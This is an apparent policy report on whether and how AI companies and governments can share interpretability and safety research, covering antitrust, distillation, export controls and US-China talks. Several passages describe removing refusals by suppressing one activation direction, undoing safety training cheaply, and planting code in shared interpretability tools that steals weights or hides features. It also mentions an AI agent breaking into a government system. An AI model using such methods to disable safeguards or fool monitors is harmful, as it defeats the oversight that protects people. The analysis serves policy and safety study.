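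In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. A few days later, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the company did not need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

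Lehane and Amodei could both be right. Lehane was defending talks OpenAI was already holding, which did not appear to concern a slowdown. Amodei wanted companies to coordinate the pace of development, which is much harder to defend under the Sherman Act.

Government officials were mostly sceptical. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work and offered to meet any company with concerns.

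Two former officials, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also saw no need for an exemption. Kanter said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. But he thinks companies can make safe products without coordinating, so his statement should do little to reassure companies considering a joint pause.

The scope of the requested exemption is unclear. Amodei called the waiver he sought narrow, but Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance, but no waiver is publicly known. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown would need special protection.

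### A bill in Congress

One senator and one representative from each party had introduced a more limited exemption on 23 July. Their Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect companies that share information, help each other or delay models to deal with certain serious risks. These include help with biological or cyber weapons, theft of a model by China, and a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or disable AI.

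The bill includes several conditions, according to Just Security:

- A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk.
- It would need internal controls on what it did with information from rivals.
- It would have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay.
- The department could ask a court to stop conduct that was likely to make the risks worse.

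A tool that detects whether a model is evading oversight would probably qualify. Research into how a model adds two numbers might not, but companies can publish that anyway.

Just Security's article favours the bill, and its writers advised the sponsors. Their best argument for legislation comes from cybersecurity. The 2014 statement did not protect companies from private lawsuits or state law, and Congress passed an exemption for sharing cyber threat information in 2015.

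The AI bill's prospects are uncertain. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured an exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, but the headline suggests that it may not have stayed in. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the exemption doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

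### Would safety rules protect the leading companies?

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, described Amodei's proposal as part of an effort by established Silicon Valley companies to shape regulation. He objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for a cartel.

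Regulation can favour large companies without anyone intending it. Suppose a law required every developer to spend $20 million on interpretability tests for each new model. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion a year, but 10% for one earning $200 million. The smaller company might abandon its model, even if it were safer than the larger company's.

Amodei has rejected the accusation that Anthropic wants rules that would protect it. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he says the company tries "very hard" to make proposals that put frontier developers at a disadvantage, and that the effect of regulation depends on what it contains. It is reasonable to judge regulation this way, since a rule that applied only to the most capable models would spare most small companies, and published tools would reduce the cost for the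 rest.

Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises. But his objection is strong against a waiver limited to the leading companies. None of the Frontier Model Forum's six members is a start-up, so if members shared safety information privately, large companies could have information that smaller ones lack. The bill in Congress would protect developers of any size, although it would not require large companies to share anything with smaller ones.

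## What security risks does sharing carry?

Sharing interpretability research can help other developers build more capable models, deeper access to a closed model can expose its design, and some findings can help people cause harm. Each risk calls for different precautions, so a developer might publish a method for finding features but keep its model's activations on its own servers and show its biological tests only to vetted researchers.

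### Can interpretability make models more capable?

A capability spillover is a gain in a model's performance that results from safety research. The best-known example from interpretability involves induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier use of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter", induction heads help the model predict "Potter" after the next "Harry".

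Anthropic's researchers described induction heads in detail in 2022. Later that year, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues turned the behaviour of induction heads into a small test for state-space models, which can process long texts with less computation than transformers. Existing state-space models did badly on the test, so the team designed a new layer to fix the weakness. A small model that combined this layer with two ordinary attention layers predicted web text slightly better than a comparable transformer.

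In this case, the researchers got a useful test from interpretability but still had to invent the layer themselves. The Qwen team used features during training, which is a more direct example, though fixing faults such as language mixing is a much smaller gain than adding a new ability.

Other interpretability work has not improved models. Sparse autoencoders did poorly on practical tasks, and circuit tracing explained some of Claude's abilities without improving them.

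The documented gains from using interpretability to train better models are small, though the public record may understate them, because a company that made such gains would have good reason not to disclose them.

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) that no single rule fits every finding. They recommended comparing how much a finding helps safety with how much it helps capabilities, showing riskier work to a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely. Joshua Achiam set a stricter standard, demanding an extraordinary public benefit.

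People may disagree partly because they worry about different harms. Suppose a published method cuts every developer's training costs by 5%. No company loses its lead, but all of them may build models with dangerous abilities a little sooner. If the leading companies share the method only among themselves, fewer developers speed up, but smaller competitors fall further behind. On current evidence, it seems reasonable to publish most interpretability methods, but to be more cautious about those that change how developers train models.

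### What can leak through deeper access?

Someone trying to imitate a model could learn more from its activations or gradients than from the same amount of its text. The text shows only the word the model chose at each step, while the activations contain the intermediate results behind that choice, including information the model never wrote down. Even the length of each list of activations reveals something about the model's design. Gradients reveal information about the model's weights because they depend directly on them.

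The difference in scale is enormous. Take an illustrative model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, each stored in 2 bytes. For every token, its activations take up

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

or about 1.3 megabytes. A token of text takes up only a few bytes. A million tokens therefore produce about 1.3 terabytes of activations, compared with roughly 4 megabytes of text.

A standard transformer with roughly 70 billion weights would take up 140 gigabytes. Its activations from a million tokens would take up about nine times as much. The gradients for a single text, with one number for each weight, would take up another 140 gigabytes. Because much of this data is repetitive, its size is only a rough guide to what it reveals, but a developer still can't treat it like ordinary chatbot answers.

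Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators could learn security secrets as well as commercial ones. An evaluator who can retrain a model and examine its safety filters may discover how to get around them. A malicious evaluator could also get help with a cyberattack from a version of the model that does not refuse such requests. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think developers can probably manage the risk.

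One precaution is to process the data on the developer's servers and limit what leaves. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens each through the illustrative model:

| What leaves the servers | Approximate size | What the evaluator can do elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations from every layer | 262 gigabytes | Search the whole model for unexpected patterns |
| Activations from one layer | 3.3 gigabytes | Train probes and search that layer |
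| One direction, averaged over many activations | 16 kilobytes | Compare it with directions from other tests |
| One score per prompt | 2 kilobytes | Check how often a known pattern appears |

Strict limits on sharing suit evaluators who already know what they are looking for. An evaluator who receives only the scores from a "deception" probe can't notice a strange pattern that nobody thought to measure. A developer could instead let the evaluator's software search all the activations on the developer's servers, then have staff check the results before releasing them. That would allow more of the research to go ahead, but the staff would see what the evaluator was testing.

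On-site work allows closer supervision. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, including staff screening, document review rooms, logs of what visitors open, and accounts that expire automatically. Evaluators would see only what their role required. These precautions can't stop an evaluator from taking what they learned to a later job with a rival, and a developer may have few people who know how to carry them out.

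Some of this work could eventually move to secure enclaves, protected computing environments that keep data hidden while a program uses it. Charnock and colleagues note that, for now, everyone involved has to be online at the same time.

### Copying a model from its answers

Rivals can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which requires only the model's answers, not its activations. Companies commonly and legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but in 2026 American developers accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission.

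In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. In September, Anthropic made a much larger accusation against Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

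| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million between May and July 2026 |

The Alibaba figure works out to about 1.6 million exchanges a day. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a 12 February letter to a congressional committee, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

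Anthropic says it linked the three campaigns it disclosed in February to particular companies with high confidence, using technical records and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the accusations, and it used them to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI supported the accusations in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they named the same four companies plus StepFun and Z.ai, and said distillation was at the core of these companies' AI development.

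Some details in the agencies' account are wrong or puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek had released R1. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, although OpenAI lets anyone download it. These problems are a reason to be careful with the specifics, but they don't disprove the main accusation.

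China rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Computer Weekly notes that many people have accused the American developers of training on others' data without permission.

If the accusations are even roughly right, rivals can learn a great deal through ordinary customer accounts. Refusing to show activations to a few vetted evaluators would not stop them. However, attempts to stop distillation can get in the way of safety research:

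- Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education and security research because people had used these routes to open fraudulent accounts.
- Distillers send large numbers of similar prompts, but so do researchers running a careful behavioural test, so a company could mistake one for the other.
- The three agencies recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers. A researcher whom a company wrongly suspected might publish results from altered answers without knowing it.

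Registering researchers with the developer would help, although it would also tell the developer who was testing its model.

Companies can cooperate against distillation by sharing technical warning signs, as Anthropic says it does with other AI developers and cloud providers. This reveals little about how the companies' models work internally.

### When a finding is dangerous in itself

A test for dangerous knowledge can contain that knowledge. To find out whether a model could help someone solve a difficult problem in making a biological weapon, researchers need questions about the problem and an answer key. A hacking test might include a working attack on software that people still use. Publishing such a test could help attackers and would also make the test less reliable, because developers might train later models on the answers.

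Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge can spread that knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues tried to avoid this in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber threats. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material, and the researchers removed sensitive information before publishing them. Anyone can run the test, but a high score is only indirect evidence that a model could help with a real attack.

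Keeping the questions secret also makes results harder to check. The institutes in the Network's pilot explained their different maths scores by comparing code and transcripts, but scientists who see only the final score of a secret biological test can't do that. A compromise is to publish the method and scores, and let a few government institutes or approved laboratories repeat the test with the real questions.

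Interpretability findings can also show people how to disable a safeguard. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models. They found that each model's refusals largely depended on a single direction in its activations. Suppressing that direction made the model comply with harmful requests.

This finding probably gave attackers only a modest advantage, because they already had cheap ways to remove safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The method worked on both an open model and a closed OpenAI model that customers could retrain. For defenders, learning that refusals depend on something so simple was an important warning.

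Publishing a finding would be riskier if it let people defeat a strong safeguard that had no other known weakness. The risk also depends on what the model can do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts to use Claude for hacking and biological misuse, among other things, so developers have to assume some readers of a safety paper will be hostile.

Researchers had reportedly found a way to get past the protections on Anthropic's newest models and use the models' full hacking abilities. An American company took the matter to senior government officials, and in June 2026 the US government responded with export controls.

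### What do export controls cover?

Published interpretability research falls outside US export controls. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the federal regulations (eCFR), the controls do not apply to unclassified technology or software that is available to the public with no restrictions on sharing it further. Posting code on a public website or presenting results at an open conference counts as publishing. There are a few exceptions, such as some encryption software. Anthropic could therefore put its circuit-tracing library online without checking whether researchers in Shanghai would use it.

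The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the export controls, has a related exemption for fundamental research. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* covers results that researchers intend to publish. If a company decides to keep its results secret, the controls can apply to them. The company may then need a licence to share them, depending on what it sends, where and to whom.

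The exemption also does not cover controlled technology that a company supplies for the research. Google, for example, could not use it to send controlled details of a closed model to a foreign university just because the university planned to publish a paper. A company may therefore face fewer legal obstacles when it publishes a tool publicly than when it sends the same tool privately to one foreign evaluator.

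In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced a control that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, anywhere in the world. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the control never covered published weights, and BIS did not believe that any model met the threshold at the time.

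The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule and has formally withdrawn it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, removed the control on weights. The new rule focuses on advanced chips and on data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to computing power. The details could still change, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

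The government has also restricted particular models without issuing a general rule. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* notes that the requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

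Two weeks later, the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July with extra safeguards, but Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions that month, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The government never published the order in the Federal Register, its official journal.

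The letter was legally unusual because BIS had previously advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the letter. The department relied on powers other than the control on weights, so withdrawing that control does not appear to prevent another such letter.

The letter restricted international research more than the old control on weights did. On its face, it covered a British government tester who only wanted to send prompts, as well as a foreign researcher studying activations at Anthropic's offices. It would not have stopped that researcher from reading a published paper about the same model.

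### What secrecy costs

Limiting access can leave dangerous faults undiscovered. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders who test only the public version of a model may see its safeguards instead of its full abilities, and that usage limits can leave them with too few responses to draw firm conclusions.

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one answer out of every 1,000. A tester who can collect only 500 answers has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of missing the fault. With 5,000 answers, the chance falls to less than 1%. Access to activations might reveal the fault with fewer answers, if the fault left a trace that the tester knew how to find.

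Security restrictions can also slow defenders, as when Hugging Face had to switch to a Chinese model to analyse the attack on it. The June letter gave foreign governments a similar reason to look for alternatives. At the G7 summit that month, French President Macron warned that the ability to turn off American models overnight would hurt both American AI companies and the economies that depend on their models.

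Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without offering an alternative may push people towards unsupervised channels. His evidence mostly concerns smuggled chips and employees who use forbidden AI tools, so it is only indirect evidence about research secrecy. But secrecy may not preserve a lead for long, because foreign developers are close behind. The National Law Review reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged one DeepSeek model to be about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026.

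Delaying publication can reduce the risk without hiding a fault permanently. Security researchers often tell a software company about a vulnerability privately and publish the details once the company has had time to fix it. AI researchers could do the same with a weakness in a closed model, although a fix might require retraining. Delay works less well for open-weight models, because people who have already downloaded a model can keep using the faulty version after its developer releases a safer one.

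## Can the United States and China share safety research?

American and Chinese researchers already share some safety research, mostly by publishing it. Their governments have moved more slowly. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, but nothing they have announced covers interpretability.

### What researchers share now

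Researchers in the United States and China work together on AI more than those in any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and stayed ahead through 2022, the last year with complete data. But most American safety research has no foreign co-authors.

These figures cover all of AI safety and end before most current interpretability methods existed, so they are a poor guide to interpretability research. Interpretability researchers can also build on each other's work without co-authoring papers. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University extended Anthropic's published circuit graphs, and anyone in America can download the sparse autoencoders that Alibaba trained for its Qwen models.

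Joint research by companies has sometimes had large effects. Microsoft set up a laboratory in China, Microsoft Research Asia, in 1998. In 2015, a team there introduced deep residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to a running total. Nearly all current language models work this way. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Both people who want more joint research and people who worry about helping a rival can cite this example.

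The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under China's industry ministry, published a set of voluntary safety commitments in 2024, and 17 companies signed in the first batch. Bucknall and colleagues think governments could agree on criteria for judging such commitments, whichever country a company comes from.

Chinese and Western scientists also meet and issue joint statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings of the kind diplomats call "track II". At a meeting in Venice, participants suggested research into verification, meaning technical ways to check a claim about an AI system without trusting whoever makes it. Participants can discuss subjects that their governments aren't ready to negotiate, but they can't commit a government or company to anything.

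Academics who work with colleagues in a rival country usually have to follow national guidance. They may need to check sanctions lists and export controls, look for military links and consider how someone could misuse the results. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this guidance contains little about particular technologies. A university could not use it to judge whether joint work on a probe is riskier than joint work on a hacking test.

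### Which areas are easier to share?

To fill that gap, Bucknall and colleagues ask four questions about any joint safety project between rivals:

- Could it make AI more capable in general, including in dangerous ways?
- Could it help the rival catch up or get ahead?
- Could it reveal other secrets? For example, researchers who study whether AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure may need to know where that infrastructure is weak.
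- Could it give the rival a chance to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

They apply these questions to four areas of research:

| Area | More capable AI in general | Help to a rival | Other secrets | Chance to do harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if both sides already know what they are checking | Inspectors could learn about hardware and security | A hidden flaw could let one side fake compliance |
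| Protocols and best practices | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable | No direct access to AI systems, but countries can bend standards to suit themselves |
| Shared infrastructure | Possible, if people reuse it | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Possible, if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, or backdoors |
| Evaluations | Unlikely, except indirectly | Possible, through methods that bring out a model's full abilities | Likely for tests of hacking or weapons knowledge | Depends on how much access joint testers get |

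They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas, though they don't advise against cooperation on the other two.

Verification is easier because it can be limited to claims that someone has already made. If a Chinese company announces that it trained a model on a particular dataset, an American verifier would only need to confirm or refute that claim. Finding out what the company had used without a claim to check would reveal far more.

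The two sides can also agree in advance on how much a verifier may see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, using sensors with a fixed resolution. The observed country can inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. A similar arrangement for AI might let a verifier confirm how much computing power a company used for training without seeing the company's code.

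Developing such methods together has a Cold War precedent. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union worked on ways to verify nuclear agreements, which helped later arms control. If rivals build a tool together, each has more reason to trust it. But each could also hide a flaw in it, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

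Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting an AI incident. They mostly record what both sides already know, so there is little to leak. Their weakness is that governments and companies often try to write international standards that favour themselves. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese actors have sometimes done this, but that it is the exception.

Shared infrastructure is harder because it has so many uses. A computing cluster for safety experiments could also be used to train a dangerous model. Large joint projects can be slow, too. ITER, a fusion project involving rival powers, is nine years behind schedule.

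Evaluations are harder to share safely, partly because testers need to bring out a model's full abilities. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. This helps testers find dangerous abilities, but it also makes the model better at other tasks. Sharing tests for false or biased answers is less risky, as is sharing work on making test results more reliable.

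This is a sensible way to compare projects, but the judgements are qualitative. The paper also does not estimate how much good each kind of cooperation would do, so a low-risk project could be useless. None of its 22 authors lists a Chinese affiliation, and officials in Beijing might weigh the same risks differently. For example, they might care more about keeping foreign inspectors out of a data centre than about losing a lead.

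### Where interpretability fits

Bucknall and colleagues do not assess interpretability. The table below applies their questions to three hypothetical US-China projects, but the answers are not theirs.

| Question | Method paper on an open-weight model | Jointly maintained software | Joint study of a closed model's activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More capable AI in general? | Slightly, on past evidence | Slightly, if developers reuse the code | Slightly, and perhaps more if it explains an ability that other models lack |
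| Help to a rival? | Little, because everyone can read the paper | Little, because both sides have the code | Yes, if the model is stronger than the rival's own |
| Other secrets? | Almost none | Few, unless companies add code for their own closed models | Yes, including parts of the model's design and security |
| Chance to do harm? | It may show how to remove a safeguard | Someone could hide malicious code in it | It may show how to get past a working product's safeguards |

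Joint research on methods for studying open-weight models is the easiest kind to defend. If researchers at Fudan and an American university studied how Qwen detects harmful requests, they would need no company secrets, and other researchers in both countries could check the results. The main exception is research that would help people disable a safeguard with no other known weakness.

Jointly maintained software is a little riskier because companies may run it on their closed models. For example, a contributor to a circuit-tracing library could add a few lines that appear to make it faster but also send the model's weights to another computer. A company could guard against this by reviewing each change and running the library on machines without an internet connection.

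Malicious code that makes the tool overlook certain features would be harder to notice, because the tool would still produce plausible graphs. Both sides' models could then look safer than they were. The maintainers could test each new version on small models with known faults, although a clever attacker might ensure the tool still found those faults.

Joint study of a closed model's activations is risky because a rival could learn how a stronger model works and where its safeguards are weak. The owner could keep the activations on its own servers and return only scores, but then the foreign researchers would have to trust that the scores were accurate, which is difficult when the two countries suspect each other of cheating.

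The reasons for optimism about verification mostly don't apply to sharing interpretability research. A verifier checks a claim that both sides already know about, whereas interpretability researchers look for things that even the model's owner may not know. This makes it hard to agree before a study on what a rival will be allowed to learn from it.

Each country's companies could instead run the same experiment on their own models. For example, Anthropic and Alibaba could both use a published method to find the activation patterns linked to a model's suspicion that it is being tested, suppress them and report how much misbehaviour increased. Bucknall and colleagues would call this coordination rather than collaboration, because the companies would work separately towards a shared goal. The companies would not see each other's activations, but one could report a false number. Research on verification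 might eventually let a company prove that it had run an agreed test on a particular model, which could make interpretability results easier to share.

### The precedent of nuclear safety locks

The best-known example of giving safety technology to a rival is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. An unauthorised Soviet explosion could have started a war that endangered both countries, so the United States gained from making Soviet weapons safer. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

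The same reasoning can apply to AI. As a made-up example, suppose country B's AI agents have a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that does 100 units of harm to country A. If A has a method that would halve that risk, giving it to B spares A an average of 1 unit of harm a year. A should share the method if helping B's AI industry would harm A by less than that, even if B offers nothing in return.

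A published method for finding a common fault in AI models could be like an early safety lock for nuclear weapons, because it is easy to explain and reveals little about any particular model. Giving the other side access to Claude's activations would be more like letting it take a warhead apart to see how the lock was fitted.

Unlike a lock, which blocks an unauthorised detonation, current interpretability methods can only sometimes reveal that a model has a problem. B could apply A's method, find nothing and still have an accident, so A's expected saving would be smaller than in the example.

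The method might also make B bolder. Suppose it halves the chance that each AI agent escapes its controls, but B feels safe enough to run three times as many agents. The expected number of escapes would rise by half (½ × 3 = 1.5). Bucknall and colleagues note that safety advances can make a system more suitable for use, which helps explain why a rival might not want to share them. This risk is a reason to watch how the other side uses a method, but a weak reason for secrecy if B would build and use the agents anyway.

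### Would talks leak secrets or slow only one side?

Opponents of cooperation worry that Chinese companies will learn more than American ones because the strongest American models are ahead of China's. The concern is reasonable for closed models but much weaker for published methods, which Chinese researchers can read whether or not the two governments are talking.

Experts can still leak unpublished knowledge when they meet. An engineer might casually mention which approaches failed, saving a rival months of work. Organisers can reduce the risk by agreeing on topics beforehand and keeping to open-weight models, but they can't remove it.

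An agreement to wait for safety results could slow only one side, but sharing results does not itself delay anyone. Suppose both countries promise to examine each new model's internals for 30 days before release, but only American companies do it. If those companies keep building the next model during the examination, each release comes out a month later, and the American lead shrinks by one month in total rather than by a month per release.

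If each test also holds up work on the next model, American companies releasing three models a year would lose about three months annually. An eight-month lead, like the one American testers estimated over a DeepSeek model in May, would disappear in less than three years. The argument for verification is therefore much stronger for an agreement on delays than for an exchange of research.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, supports competing with China as well as talking to it. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said the United States was tightening limits on advanced chips and remote access to them.

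Chinese officials and experts see those limits as the problem. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the US rules of 16 November on remote access to advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, told the newspaper that the US needed to take concrete steps to address the "negative factors" it had introduced.

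The chip rules don't stop Chinese researchers from reading or publishing interpretability papers, but they would probably make a shared computing cluster for safety research much harder to set up, because the cluster would give researchers in both countries access to advanced chips.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

AI first became a main subject of a US-China summit in 2023, when President Joe Biden met President Xi Jinping. US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

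President Donald Trump's administration started a new round of talks with China in September 2026, and the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led them, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

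After their summit in Washington, Trump and Xi announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ slightly. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term, and said they would resume "by November". China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue" and said they would resume "in November".

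The channel could be useful if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese government system, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks it is unclear how either country would convince the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack. Logs and transcripts would probably be the first evidence. An interpretability study might help explain why the agent acted, but it would take longer and require access that neither government has offered the other.

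A government can warn another government only about incidents it knows about. After the Australian breach, a hotline between governments would not have spread the news any sooner unless OpenAI had also been required to tell the US government quickly.

The governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer on each side.

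玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, raises similar questions from the Chinese side. The account, which has links to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people including someone involved in the Chinese negotiations and a core participant in unofficial US-China dialogues. It suggests three subjects for the November talks:

- what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control over a model
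- which incidents each country must report, how quickly and in what detail, and what happens if it doesn't
- how to give China a full part in discussions of AI and let more countries be heard

The commentary gives a practical reason for reporting incidents. Without reports, nobody can build the record of cases needed to learn how the risks are changing. It also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thinks his state could begin building trust and rules with China while the federal government moves more slowly.

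The request to involve more countries may be difficult for Washington. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Chinese scientists took part in the Singapore Consensus, but China doesn't belong to the Network, whose ten members test models jointly and are agreeing on best practice.

Bessent's priorities partly overlap with the Chinese list. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Advice on how to run a good test is what Bucknall and colleagues call a protocol, which is fairly easy to share. Sharing the questions in a biological weapons test would be much riskier. Such an exchange could also include advice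 on checking a probe for false alarms, but Bessent did not mention interpretability.

### What came out of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day, Trump announced that the two leaders would create "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would be or how they would apply, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement was still a change for Trump, who in September had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

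Bessent said more specifically that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reports that this was not in any written statement after the talks, and Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention military AI. The general Chinese wording is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it.

As Bessent described it, the understanding goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Interpretability would be of limited help, because a monitor would mostly need to know what soldiers do with a model's recommendations.

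In the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing an AI system. The talks could move closer to interpretability if those requirements included tests of a model's internals. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

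United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November and that their teams were working on the agenda and participant list. It is unclear whether the meeting went ahead or what it achieved. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

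## What new arrangements have been proposed?

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that would test the most capable AI models before release. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out three steps for slowing AI development, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety standards. Other proposals include an international research institute, an arrangement for countries without a leading AI company to pool their resources, and a treaty. These last three exist in several versions, so the table describes them only in general terms.

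| Proposal | Who would join | What they would share | Who would check | Who would pay | Effect on interpretability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
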